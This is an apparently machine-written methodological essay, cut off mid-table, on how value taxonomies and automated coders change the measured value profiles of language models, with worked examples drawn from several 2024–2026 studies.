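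For example, a reply to someone whose friend wants to borrow money might encourage generosity but recommend a frank talk about repayment. The first rule gives this reply one label, perhaps "honesty". The second requires ten judgments, one for each Schwartz value, and the third might produce the labels "generosity", "honesty" and "financial prudence". If a researcher used the second rule for Schwartz's scheme and the third for a bottom-up one, differences in the results would reflect the rules as well as the schemes.

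A "none of these" option matters most when coders use a scale. *Value Faces* (2026) rates people's conversations on each of Schwartz's ten values from 1, for the inverse of the value, to 5, for a strong demonstration. In pilot tests without a "No data" option, the coding models gave artificially low ratings to values that hadn't come up, so a conversation about spreadsheets could be rated as opposing tradition.

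*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026), a study of online comments, also has a code for values that a comment doesn't express. It records only whether each of nineteen values is present, because presence may be a more reliable signal than fine differences in strength. Presence is also easier to compare between schemes, since a strength rating of 4 for benevolence may not indicate the same strength as a 4 for "emotional support".

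### Four conclusions that a taxonomy might change

| Conclusion | What to calculate under each scheme | What would show a scheme effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which value ranks first | The order of two groups of categories that exist in both schemes, such as care for people and personal success | The order reverses |
| Which of two models scores higher | The difference between the models on a matched category | The difference changes sign, or clearly changes size |
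| How strongly values depend on the task | The distance between the profiles for different tasks | A pair of tasks looks alike under one scheme and different under the other |
| Whether a kind of value is seen at all | The share of responses in which the coder records it | One scheme finds it regularly, while the other has nowhere to record it |

In each case, the change has to be larger than the change between two passes under the same scheme.

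The first conclusion requires more than a new category name at the top of the list. The researcher has to decide beforehand which categories in each scheme count as care for people, then check whether that group still ranks first.

An invented example for the second conclusion uses 100 replies from each of two models. The matched category is again care for people.

| | Under both schemes | Schwartz's only | Bottom-up only | Neither |
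|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 | 12 | 6 | 44 |
| Model B | 36 | 4 | 16 | 44 |

Under Schwartz's scheme, A shows care in 50 replies and B in 40, so A leads by 10 points. Under the bottom-up scheme, A shows care in 44 and B in 52, so B leads by 8. Switching schemes therefore shifts the difference between A and B by 18 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the replies are independent. If the researcher had coded different replies under each scheme, the standard error would be about 10, and the same 18-point shift would be much less convincing.

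The researcher can also read the 38 replies that the schemes treat differently. For example, B may often soften the tone of people's emails, which the bottom-up coder counts as care and the Schwartz coder counts as conformity because of the politeness. The researcher would then know which definition to examine, which they couldn't learn from the two percentages alone.

For the third conclusion, a simple measure of the distance between two tasks is

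*D* = ½ Σ*ᵢ* |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of category *i* among the labels for each task. It is 0 when the profiles are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. Suppose the labels for coding are 40% clarity, 20% rigour and 40% warmth, and those for essay feedback are 20%, 40% and 40%. Then *D* is 0.2. If another scheme combines clarity and rigour, *D* is 0, and the values seem not to depend on the task at all.

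Combining categories can lower *D* but never raise it, so coarse schemes tend to make values look stable. It is therefore safer to compare the order of the differences between tasks under each scheme than their sizes. For example, a researcher could check whether programming differs more from grief support than from essay feedback under both schemes.

Reading the two lists partly settles the fourth conclusion, since Schwartz's list has no category for logical coherence. But the coder may file a carefully reasoned reply under achievement instead of choosing "none of these", which would overstate how common achievement is.

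### Five theories applied to the same choices

The cleanest published example changes only how the researchers group value labels. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write more than 50,000 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and the values behind each. In one, a guest dislikes a dish that a friend has cooked, and eating it is linked to care while leaving it is linked to honesty. The researchers dropped rare values, leaving 301, and sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, 1,360 in all.

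Six models then chose an action in every dilemma. A model's preference for a value is the number of times it chose the action with that value minus the number of times it chose the other, adjusted for how common the value is. The researchers sorted the 301 values into the categories of five theories, not including Schwartz's, so the dilemmas, choices and original labels stayed the same while the scheme changed.

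The taxonomy affects how the dilemmas are described, even before any model has made a choice. Under Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, fairness comes first with 35%. Under Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, self-esteem comes first with over 40%. Truthfulness comes first under Aristotle's virtues, with more than half, and trust does under Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. All four describe the same dilemmas correctly, so which value comes first depends heavily on the taxonomy.

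The models' choices also look different under each theory.

| Theory | Where the models agree | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | All favour self-expression over survival | Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B neglect secular-rational values, unlike the others |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Similar on care, authority and purity | The same two models neglect fairness, and are 9.5 points below the others |
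| Maslow's needs | All neglect safety | GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B favour self-esteem and belonging more strongly |
| Aristotle's virtues | All neglect ambition and friendliness | Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B neglect truthfulness by 7.9% on average, and the others favour it by 9.4% |
| Plutchik's emotions | Similar on joy, fear, optimism and trust | GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B are slightly higher on trust |

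The models appear to differ little when only the emotions are considered, but the virtues show two groups about 17 points apart on truthfulness. The taxonomy therefore affects whether the models appear to differ, though it doesn't clearly reverse any comparison. GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B are above Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral on both truthfulness and trust, by very different amounts. The results also agree for the closest match between two theories, which is between survival (including physical and economic security) and safety. All six models neglect both.

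Some of this agreement is built in, because all the theories use the same 301 labels and one label can count toward several theories. Chiu and colleagues also adjust the scores separately for each category, so a 9-point gap in one theory isn't strictly comparable to a 9-point gap in another.

A more basic limit is that GPT-4 attached the values to the actions in advance. A model that chooses to eat the disliked dish is labelled as valuing care, even if it would have explained the choice by saying that food shouldn't go to waste. Regrouping labels takes little work, but recovering a value that the first round of labelling missed requires reading the text again.

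### One decoder for several value systems

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, built a tool that can read the same text under any list of values. It works in three stages:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the text into short statements that each express a value, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights.
2. A version of Llama-3-8B, which the researchers trained for this purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes it. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. On 50 values kept out of training, the model was right about relevance 90% of the time and about support or opposition 91.5% of the time.
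3. The tool averages the scores over all relevant statements, so that each value gets a result between −1 and 1.

The second stage takes the value as an input, so researchers can change the taxonomy without changing the coder. Ye and colleagues applied the tool to 17 models under four systems: Schwartz's ten values, the Values Survey Module (six dimensions for comparing national cultures), the Life Values Inventory, and a scale for the need for closure (the wish for definite answers).

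One of their experiments holds the responses fixed. The models answered 100 prompts from a safety benchmark, and the tool scored the answers under each system. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from these scores which of two models was safer according to the benchmark. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Value system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Values Survey Module | 86% |
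| Schwartz's ten values | 73% |
| Life Values Inventory | 72% |
| Need for closure | 57% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that Schwartz's system may not be the best choice for this purpose. They may be right, but the test is small. Each round trained on nine models and tested on four, which form six pairs, so one more correct pair raises a round's accuracy by 17 points. The top two systems are 13 points apart. Adding Schwartz's values to the Values Survey Module lowered accuracy from 86% to 76%. Extra information shouldn't hurt a classifier with enough data, so the ranking may partly reflect how badly the classifier overfits the nine training models under each system.

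Also, none of the four conclusions in the table above is about predicting safety. A scheme could predict safety scores well and still give a poor account of which values a model expresses most.

The value profiles in the same paper are closer to those conclusions, but they aren't a pure re-coding, because GPT-4o wrote five questions for each value, so the questions partly change with the value system. The profiles still show how much can depend on the choice between similarly named values. GPT-4-turbo scores 0.70 on Schwartz's self-direction, 0.08 on the Life Values Inventory's independence, and −0.06 on the Values Survey Module's individualism, so it appears to strongly favor autonomy on the first list and to be nearly neutral on the other two.

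The profiles also allow a rough check of whether models rank similarly on matched categories from different taxonomies. Across the 17 models, benevolence in Schwartz's system and concern for others in the Life Values Inventory correlate at only 0.38. The chat model InternLM-7B scores higher than Llama-2-7B on benevolence (1.00 to 0.93) but lower on concern for others (0.76 to 0.87). Three other matched pairs, such as hedonism and indulgence, correlate at 0.61 to 0.65. If rankings also changed when the questions were identical, that would be a clear effect of the taxonomy.

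### A system built for models against one built for people

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* uses the same decoder to compare its own five values with Schwartz's. It starts with 123 detailed values, such as equity, boldness and objectivity, taken from text that models wrote, and measures them in the answers of 33 models. Each model answers under 21 instructions, such as to act as an assistant that wants an exciting life, which makes 693 subjects.

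Principal component analysis sorts values that rise and fall together across these subjects into five groups: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Each detailed value draws on the answers to all 123 questions, so both schemes use the same text.

The comparison measures how well each scheme predicts which detailed values go together. If a scheme puts equity and teamwork in one category, subjects that score high on equity should also tend to score high on teamwork. The table has two measures of fit, CFI and RMSEA, and the results of a safety test like the one above. CFI should be high (researchers usually want at least 0.90), and RMSEA should be low.

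| Scheme | CFI | RMSEA | Safety prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five values for models | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% |
| Schwartz's four broad values | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% |

The five-value system has the best CFI, though still well below 0.90, and its RMSEA is slightly worse than that of both versions of Schwartz's system. The comparison also favours the five-value system, because its categories come from half of the measurements and the test uses the other half, from the same kinds of models and questions. For Schwartz's system, an embedding model sorted the detailed values into his categories by similarity of meaning, and it isn't obvious where "objectivity" or "logic" should go. A reverse test could start from the items that mark Schwartz's values and measure how well the five new categories organise them.

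In the safety column, going from Schwartz's ten values to his four raises accuracy by 7 points, and going from his four to the new five adds another 6. This suggests that regrouping one theory's values makes about as much difference as replacing the theory, but neither gain is certain because the results vary widely between rounds (the paper gives ±15 and ±16 points for Schwartz's versions). Even so, a study that compares "Schwartz" with "bottom-up" should try more than one version of each before it attributes a difference to where the categories came from.

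### Using the bottom-up labels outside Claude's own conversations

*Values in the Wild* derived its labels bottom-up from Claude's users and their tasks. Other researchers have since applied those labels to prompts and models not used to create them, which shows that the taxonomy can be separated from the task mix.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 labels and had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers also created versions in which the user leans towards one of the values. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests, which twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered.

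The researchers coded the answers in two ways. In the first, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used it to grade all twelve answers. In the second, Claude 4 Opus named the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others did, and an embedding model matched these to the 26 middle-level categories.

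Under the second method, Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility, Gemini for emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok for efficiency. The differences between companies' models were less clear on business effectiveness, personal growth and social justice. Every model received the same requests, so the task mix can't explain the differences, though it could in a comparison of real traffic.

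They also don't measure how common a value is. If every model were helpful in nearly all its answers, helpfulness would never count as distinctive. The labels and the coder also both come from Claude, which may make some features of other companies' models harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues' stress test used only one taxonomy. Coding the same answers with Schwartz's ten values would show whether the companies' models still differ.

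A later note on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, turns the grades into rankings. Its author, Tim, treats each of 43,960 requests from the stress test as a contest between its two values and fits a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of model that lies behind chess ratings. Each value gets a strength θ, and

*P*(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

with an extra term for requests that lean towards one side. For example, the strengths of "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 7.10 in Grok 4, so the model should favour dramatic craft in about 99.9% of neutral contests. In GPT-4.1 mini they differ by 1.73, which gives 85%.

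To check the rankings, Tim fitted them on 90% of the contests, predicted the rest, and repeated this 50 times. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Weak results could mean that a model has no firm priorities, or that its priorities depend on the situation, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for. The labels may also be too fine-grained. With 3,302 labels in these data, each value appears in only about 27 contests on average.

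Tim also had a language model merge near-identical labels, which left 2,940. This is a small change of scheme applied to the same answers, and he suggests that stronger merging might predict better. Researchers could test much larger changes on the same data by merging the labels into 266, 26 and five categories, or into Schwartz's ten, and checking whether the rankings and the differences between models remain. Contests between two values in the same category would drop out, which would be about a fifth of all contests with five equal categories.

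A third group reused Anthropic's prompt for finding values instead of the finished list, with a different coder, a small Mistral model. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to express one of fifteen values, such as empathy or honesty, and looked at which other values changed.

The researchers give three reasons for not using Schwartz's values. His framework assumes a respondent with coherent preferences about the world, the values are hard to interpret, and they aren't easy to express in a conversation. The first reason applies mainly to the questionnaire. A coder can look for benevolence in a reply without assuming that the model has any preferences, so the researchers' objection to the taxonomy is partly an objection to self-report. Re-coding their own texts with Schwartz's values could test the third reason.

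Their results also bear on the larger disagreement, though they don't discuss this. The trained models wrote essays, raps and other texts on political issues, and the coder listed the values in them. For models that had already been instruction-trained, the five most common values were usually ones like respect, empathy, inclusivity, justice and transparency. Helpfulness, professionalism, clarity and thoroughness, the most common values in Claude's conversations, don't appear in the top five for any of the fifteen target values.

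The same bottom-up instructions don't always produce a profile full of practical values. The coder, the models and the subject matter all changed, and the training pushed the models towards particular values, so we can't say which of these was responsible. But even when the researchers tried and failed to induce violence, the leading values were respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice and empathy. Political writing gives a model many reasons to mention justice and few to show practical values such as thoroughness, so I expect the task explains a large part of the difference.

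The labels are also more reliable for some values than others. When people checked samples for each of the fifteen values, they confirmed the target value 77% of the time on average, but 99% for violence and only 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it from every chatbot. If so, a change of scheme could appear to affect empathy more than violence just because the coder's labels for empathy are less reliable.

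### Real conversations are still waiting for a second coding

Researchers have coded real conversations under one scheme at a time. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) selected 187 ethically sensitive conversations, containing 593 replies, from 16,908 sessions with a careers chatbot that a European employment service ran on ChatGPT. They used concepts from an engineering standard for ethical design to identify values that the replies undermined, and found nine core values, including truthfulness. Coding the same replies under Schwartz's scheme might not give truthfulness its own category, but nobody has tried it.

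*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* comes closest to double coding, with a small check of 512 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, for both its own 123 values and Schwartz's ten. All the conversations contain at least six of the 123 values, while Schwartz's ten cover 93% of them. The paper presents this as a weakness of Schwartz's scheme, though 93% seems rather good to me for ten categories.

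The check doesn't give a value profile under either scheme, so it can't show whether any ranking changes. The coder assigned an average of 47.6 values per conversation, more than a third of the list, which suggests it counts even faint connections. The sample also covers only four kinds of conversation, including describing characters and developing business strategies, and leaves out ordinary programming.

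A proper test could use public logs such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, both of which Huang and colleagues cite. A modest version could take 250 conversations from each of eight tasks, including programming, and keep only the first message and reply. Coding these 2,000 replies twice under Schwartz's ten values and twice under the 26 bottom-up categories would take 8,000 labellings, which a small research group could easily manage.

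Such a test could answer the questions about ranking, task dependence and missing values. It would be less suitable for comparing models, because each model in the logs had its own users and requests. For that comparison, researchers could send the same 2,000 first messages to both models and code the new replies. The messages would still come from real users.

The logs contain replies from old models and may not represent today's users. This matters less for measuring the effect of the coding scheme than for describing a model's values, because both schemes are applied to the same replies. It could still change the size of the effect, since Schwartz's values and the bottom-up categories might agree closely on advice about a family quarrel and hardly at all on a request to tidy up some code. The study should therefore report results for each task as well as overall.

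## Making taxonomies comparable and checking the coder

Coding the same responses with two taxonomies holds the text, tasks and model fixed, but other differences can still look like findings about values. The taxonomies usually differ in how many categories they have and how much of the text those categories cover. Researchers may also count labels differently under each taxonomy, and a coder may apply one more accurately than the other.

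### Splitting and dropping categories

Suppose a coder has written 1,000 value labels for a set of replies. Of these, 400 are practical, 250 are epistemic, 200 are benevolence, and 150 are spread across other values. The table shows the same labels under three schemes.

| | Broad categories | Practical and epistemic split up | No place for practical or epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 40% | eight categories of 5% each | – |
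| Epistemic | 25% | five categories of 5% each | – |
| Benevolence | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| Various others | 15% | 15% | 43% |

With broad categories, practical values rank first. If the researcher splits practical values into eight equal parts, such as efficiency and thoroughness, and epistemic values into five, each part has only 50 labels, and benevolence ranks first with 200. The third scheme has no category for practical or epistemic values, so those 650 labels drop out. Benevolence then has 200 of the remaining 350 labels, or 57%, even though the replies are the same.

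If the third scheme is Schwartz's and has no "none of these" option, the coder may instead put the practical labels under achievement and the epistemic labels under self-direction. Benevolence would then rank third.

Matching the number of categories helps reduce the effect of splitting one value into several. Schwartz's four broad values are a fair match for the five top-level categories of Huang and colleagues, and his nineteen narrow values are a rougher match for their 26. But two taxonomies of equal size can still divide values differently, for example if one has six categories for kinds of competence and the other has six for kinds of kindness. Comparing totals for groups of categories is safer because splitting a group doesn't change its total, so the eight practical categories still add up to 400.

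Group totals don't help when labels are left unclassified, so a study should report the unclassified rate and give shares of all labels as well as of the classified ones. In the example, benevolence has 57% of the classified labels and 65% of all labels are unclassified, so a reader can work out that benevolence has 20% of all labels.

Text can go unclassified because it expresses no value. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested how well models detect Schwartz's nineteen values in sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Human annotators had found no value in about half of those sentences. A researcher can read a sample of the unclassified replies, separate those that express no value, those whose value the taxonomy lacks, and those whose value the coder missed, and count only the second group against the taxonomy.

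### Testing a crosswalk in both directions

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. With a good one, researchers could compare published profiles without recoding anything. Huang and colleagues sketch one by matching their own categories to Schwartz's values and to an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. For example, they match Schwartz's stimulation with both intellectual curiosity and "playfulness and humor".

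This mapping starts from Schwartz's values and looks for their counterparts in the other scheme. Mapping in the opposite direction can give a very different result. Suppose a coder labels 1,000 replies under both schemes and finds stimulation in 60 of them, curiosity in 200 and playfulness in 50. No reply shows both curiosity and playfulness.

- From Schwartz to bottom-up: 55 of the 60 stimulation replies also have one of the two bottom-up labels (92%).
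- From bottom-up to Schwartz: only those 55 of the 250 replies with a bottom-up label also have stimulation (22%).

Converting bottom-up labels with the crosswalk would put stimulation in 250 replies, while the Schwartz coder found it in 60, even though the crosswalk looks excellent on the first test.

A one-to-many mapping needs weights, which researchers can estimate from replies coded under both schemes. If the Schwartz coder labels 60% of the curiosity replies as self-direction and 20% as stimulation, and gives the other 20% no label, then 500 new curiosity labels convert to 300 for self-direction, 100 for stimulation and 100 with no label. The weights may not carry over to other material, since curiosity in a chat about backpacking is more likely to count as stimulation than curiosity in a chemistry lesson. Researchers should therefore test them on tasks not used to estimate them. The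 weights could also differ between models, so the mapping is a poor tool for comparing two models that differ mainly in the kind of curiosity they show.

Even datasets based on Schwartz's theory can be hard to map onto each other. Yeste and Rosso considered training their models on one set of labelled texts and testing them on another, but the labels don't correspond one to one, and they left that test to future work.

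### How often a value appears and whether it wins

The counting rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose practical values appear in 40 of 100 replies, with three such labels in each, and care for people appears in 60, with one label in each. Practical values rank first by share of labels (120 of 180), but care for people ranks first by share of replies (60 of 100). Both rankings are correct, so both codings need to use the same rule.

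Presence and priority differ more than these two ways of counting do. Label counts measure presence, which is how often a value appears, while questionnaires and forced choices are meant to measure priority, which is the value a model favours when it can't serve both of two values. A study that counts labels under one taxonomy and ranks choices under the other will therefore find a difference that may have nothing to do with the categories.

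*STONIC*, which tested models on the same situations with ratings, choices and free answers, reports figures for both. Its main scorer records whether each of Schwartz's ten values appears in a free answer and whether the answer supports it (up to +1) or opposes it (down to −1). The last column gives each value's rank when models had to choose between two ready-made replies.

| Value | Found in free answers | Average direction when found | Rank in choices |
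|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 28% | +0.30 | 1 |
| Achievement | 21% | +0.66 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 16% | +0.89 | 4 |
| Power | 7% | −0.03 | 10 |
| Universalism | 5% | +0.96 | 6 |

Self-direction appears most often, but the answers support it much less clearly than they support benevolence. Universalism is the rarest of the ten values, yet answers that mention it nearly always support it. Achievement is the second most common value but ranks second to last in the models' choices. Some of that drop may come from the ready-made replies, which the models didn't write, and the columns average over somewhat different sets of models. Still, the first column alone is a poor guide to what these models choose.

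### Stated values and implied ones

Huang and colleagues ran a second analysis that changed only the instruction to the coder. This time the coder named only what the assistant explicitly said about its beliefs, preferences or intentions, rather than both stated and implied values. The coder could still invent its own labels.

The most common stated values are completely different from the most common values in the main analysis. Helpfulness and professionalism are the most common in the main analysis, each appearing in more than a fifth of conversations. Among the stated values, intellectual honesty appears in 2.6%, harm prevention in 0.9% and epistemic humility in 0.8%. Claude states its values more often when it resists or reframes what a user wants, so the stated values come disproportionately from moments of disagreement.

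Two examples from the WildChat logs show how the main and stricter instructions differ. In one, a user wants shorter titles for listings of party decorations and artificial desserts. The main instruction produces the labels "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence", and the stricter one produces none. In the other, a user wants proof that Islam forbids currency trading, and the assistant presents several views and recommends asking a scholar. Both instructions produce "epistemic humility" and "deference to expertise", but only the main one produces "religious respect" and "neutrality".

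The stricter instruction also excludes ordinary politeness and professionalism unless the assistant gives them special emphasis, whereas the main analysis deliberately includes them. The coder would therefore record helpfulness and professionalism less often even if Claude frequently stated them. We can't tell how much of the change comes from this exclusion and how much from the difference between stating and implying values.

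Either way, the prominence of service values in the best-known bottom-up profile depends on a choice unrelated to its categories. The prominence of epistemic values depends less on that choice, since intellectual honesty and epistemic humility are among the leading stated values. This makes it harder to attribute the whole conflict with questionnaire results to the taxonomy. In a questionnaire, a model states its values, so the stated profile is arguably the closer comparison, though even that profile doesn't resemble Schwartz's list.

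### Five scorers, one set of answers

The comparison so far has kept the coder fixed. *STONIC* varies it by running five automatic scorers on the same free answers and reporting the results in Schwartz's ten values. The five scorers combine three tools.

- ValueLlama, the model that Ye and colleagues trained, judges whether short statements extracted from an answer support or oppose each value.
- DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained on arguments that people had labelled, reports only whether a value is present. One version reads the same extracted statements as ValueLlama, another reads the answer sentence by sentence, and a third reads it whole.
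- FULCRA gives each answer a positive or negative score on every value.

The sentence-by-sentence version is the reference for the fourth column, which doesn't mean that it is the most accurate.

| Scorer | Answers with any nonzero score | Answers with a score of at least 0.5 | Same top value as the reference | Top value overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | 53.1% | 50.9% | 31.3% | Benevolence |
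| DeBERTa, extracted statements | 96.3% | 23.2% | 58.8% | Universalism |
| DeBERTa, sentences | 97.1% | 29.9% | reference | Security |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | 97.1% | 62.9% | 82.2% | Security |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 97.0% | 32.1% | Benevolence |

If any nonzero score counts, 53% of answers express a value according to ValueLlama and 97% according to the reference. With a cutoff of 0.5, the shares are 51% and 30%, so the order reverses. Papers should report the cutoff they use, because it is also a counting rule.

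The two scorers differ most strikingly on universalism, which ranks ninth of ten with ValueLlama and first with DeBERTa, although both scored the same extracted statements. In the comparison of elicitation methods, universalism fell from second in the questionnaire to ninth in the free answers. ValueLlama produced the ninth-place rank, so much of the fall could be due to the scorer. A small audit supports this explanation, since DeBERTa often labelled explicit concern for the environment as universalism where ValueLlama assigned no value.

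Scorers can sometimes disagree without either being wrong. An answer that warns against domination mentions power and opposes it, so a scorer that detects presence should report power, and one that measures support should give it a negative score. But the audit also included eight answers chosen because ValueLlama found no value and DeBERTa found a strong one, and all eight explicitly stated a value. Answers selected this way can't show how often ValueLlama misses values, but they do show that its zeros aren't reliable evidence of absence.

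Changing the scorer affects the sign of the results less than it affects the labels. The average similarity between free answers and the other two formats has the same sign with every scorer in at least 94.4% of the profiles that the researchers could compare. A different scorer can therefore change which value ranks first without changing a broad conclusion.

### What people say about the same answers

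For *STONIC*, people also annotated 200 of the free answers, 50 from each collection of situations. Three annotators judged, for each of the ten values, whether an answer supported it, opposed it, mentioned it without a clear direction or didn't contain it. On whether a value was present, they agreed 73.8% of the time. Since agreement by chance would be about 55%, the researchers report Fleiss's kappa, which is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

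κ = (0.738 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) ≈ 0.415

This is usually considered moderate agreement. The majority label served as the standard for three of the scorers. The table gives F1, an accuracy measure that falls when a scorer misses values or reports ones that are absent, and AUROC, the probability that a scorer gives a higher score to a value that is present than to one that is absent. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

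| Scorer | Answers | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULCRA | 91 | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | 200 | 0.784 | 0.629 |
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | 200 | 0.585 | 0.329 |

ValueLlama does little better than guessing at detecting whether a value is present. This matters for other studies because ValueLlama is the main scorer in *STONIC* and several comparisons of value systems rely on it. Its developers trained it instead to judge whether short statements support or oppose a value, and it did well at that on their own test data.

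FULCRA matches people best, but it may not be the best coder for ranking values. It finds several values in nearly every answer, and the median gap between its two highest scores is only 0.00024, so its choice of a top value is close to arbitrary. Its figures also come from fewer than half of the answers, and the reference scorer wasn't part of this check. Researchers may need different coders for detecting whether a value appears and for identifying which value leads.

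### Errors that favour one value over another

A coder's mistakes can change the order of values in a profile if they fall more on some values than on others, whereas evenly spread mistakes would mostly blur the differences between values. Chetvergov and colleagues show that the mistakes are often uneven. They gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked for the three values each text expressed most clearly. The 20 models with reliable output put the right value first 68.3% of the time and among the top three 89.2% of the time.

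| Confusion | This way round | In reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism read as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity read as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition read as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation read as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The first three confusions go mostly in one direction. For example, a demand for equal treatment of everyone tends to become a story about kindness to someone, and a text about following a rule tends to become one about the safety the rule provides. Stimulation and hedonism are confused with each other in both directions.

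Errors that run mostly in one direction can reverse a ranking. Suppose 200 replies express universalism and 150 express benevolence. At the rates in the table, and with no other mistakes, the coder would move 59 replies from universalism to benevolence and about 4 the other way. It would then report 205 replies for benevolence and 145 for universalism. Benevolence also ranks first in several of the text-based profiles of language models, so it is worth checking for this error before interpreting that result.

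Coders differed widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B had an overall accuracy of 85.9% and made most of these mistakes less often. Errors were hardly more similar within model families than between them, so checking one coder provides little evidence about others in its family.

The coders would probably do worse on ordinary texts, because the texts in this test are unusually clear. To build the test, the researchers had two models label 43,165 candidate texts, then drew the final 1,000 from the roughly one third on which both models chose the same value. On the other hand, the prompt forced a choice and gave only the names of the values, without definitions. A proper codebook might prevent some of the confusions.

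The task was harder in the study by Yeste and Rosso, which used nineteen categories and real political sentences that could each have more than one value. The best language model not trained on the task averaged an F1 of 0.241 across the values, even with definitions in the prompt. A much smaller model trained on the task reached 0.314. We can't attribute the difference from 68.3% to the number of categories alone, because the texts, the task and the accuracy measure also differed.

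They also varied the coder's instructions. Adding two short notes on the theory, chosen to suit the sentence being labelled, raised the language models' F1 by about 0.02 on average, while randomly chosen notes barely helped one of them. The notes could also push labels towards the values they described. In one document, notes on the security of society helped a trained model label a sentence about immigration correctly, but then led it to wrongly assign the same value to a sentence about irregular arrivals. A codebook that describes one value vividly and another vaguely could similarly push labels towards the first.

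### When accuracy differs between the schemes

If the coder is equally accurate under two taxonomies, its errors may largely cancel in the comparison. Unequal accuracy can create a scheme effect from nothing. Let *p* be the true share of replies that show care for people, *s* the share of those that the coder finds, and *f* the share of the other replies in which it reports care by mistake. Then

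reported share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose 40% of replies show care, and under both schemes the coder wrongly marks care in 5% of the rest. Under the first scheme, the coder finds 90% of the true cases and reports care in 39% of all replies. Under the second, it finds 60% of the true cases and reports care in 27%. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the coder missing more true cases under the second scheme, though it looks like an effect of the taxonomy.

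Researchers can correct for this if people have labelled a sample of replies under both schemes, which gives estimates of *s* and *f* for each:

*p* = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The second scheme then gives (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.40, the same as the first. The correction works only if the error rates are the same for every group in the comparison. If the coder misses care more often in blunt replies than in warm ones, a blunt model needs its own error-rate estimates. The human labels are also imperfect, as the moderate agreement in *STONIC* shows.

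Accuracy is usually higher with broad categories, because confusing two values in the same category, such as universalism and benevolence within self-transcendence, no longer counts as an error. When Chetvergov and colleagues merged Schwartz's ten values into his four broad categories, accuracy rose from 68% to 82%. But more than half of the original errors confused values from different broad categories, and the models still overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points. Comparing results from four categories with results from nineteen therefore involves a difference in the coder's accuracy as well as in the level of detail.

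### Coders from the same family

Researchers now often use a language model to label text written by the same model or a related one. Huang and colleagues used Claude to label Claude's conversations and had people check the labels on 80 of them. The labels matched human judgment in 98.8% of cases.

But the reviewers saw the model's labels and judged whether those labels were reasonable and covered the values the reviewers would have thought of themselves. That is easier than producing the same labels independently, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test agreement between reviewers. The result of a check also depends heavily on its criterion. For the Russian texts, at least one of two human annotators chose the reference value in 95% of cases, but both did so in only 61%.

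The reviewers also encountered a problem that measuring agreement between coders cannot solve. If a user asks Claude to write a prayer, the coder may record religious devotion as one of Claude's values, although Claude may only be doing what the user asked. A Claude coder and a human coder could agree because they both made this mistake.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected short morals for summaries of 14 novels, each in 14 languages. People wrote 588 of the morals, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 392. The two models, which come from different companies, then coded every moral for Schwartz's ten values. The table shows how often they coded a moral as expressing none of the ten.

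| Coder | Human morals | Model morals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% | 33.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% | 4.7 points |

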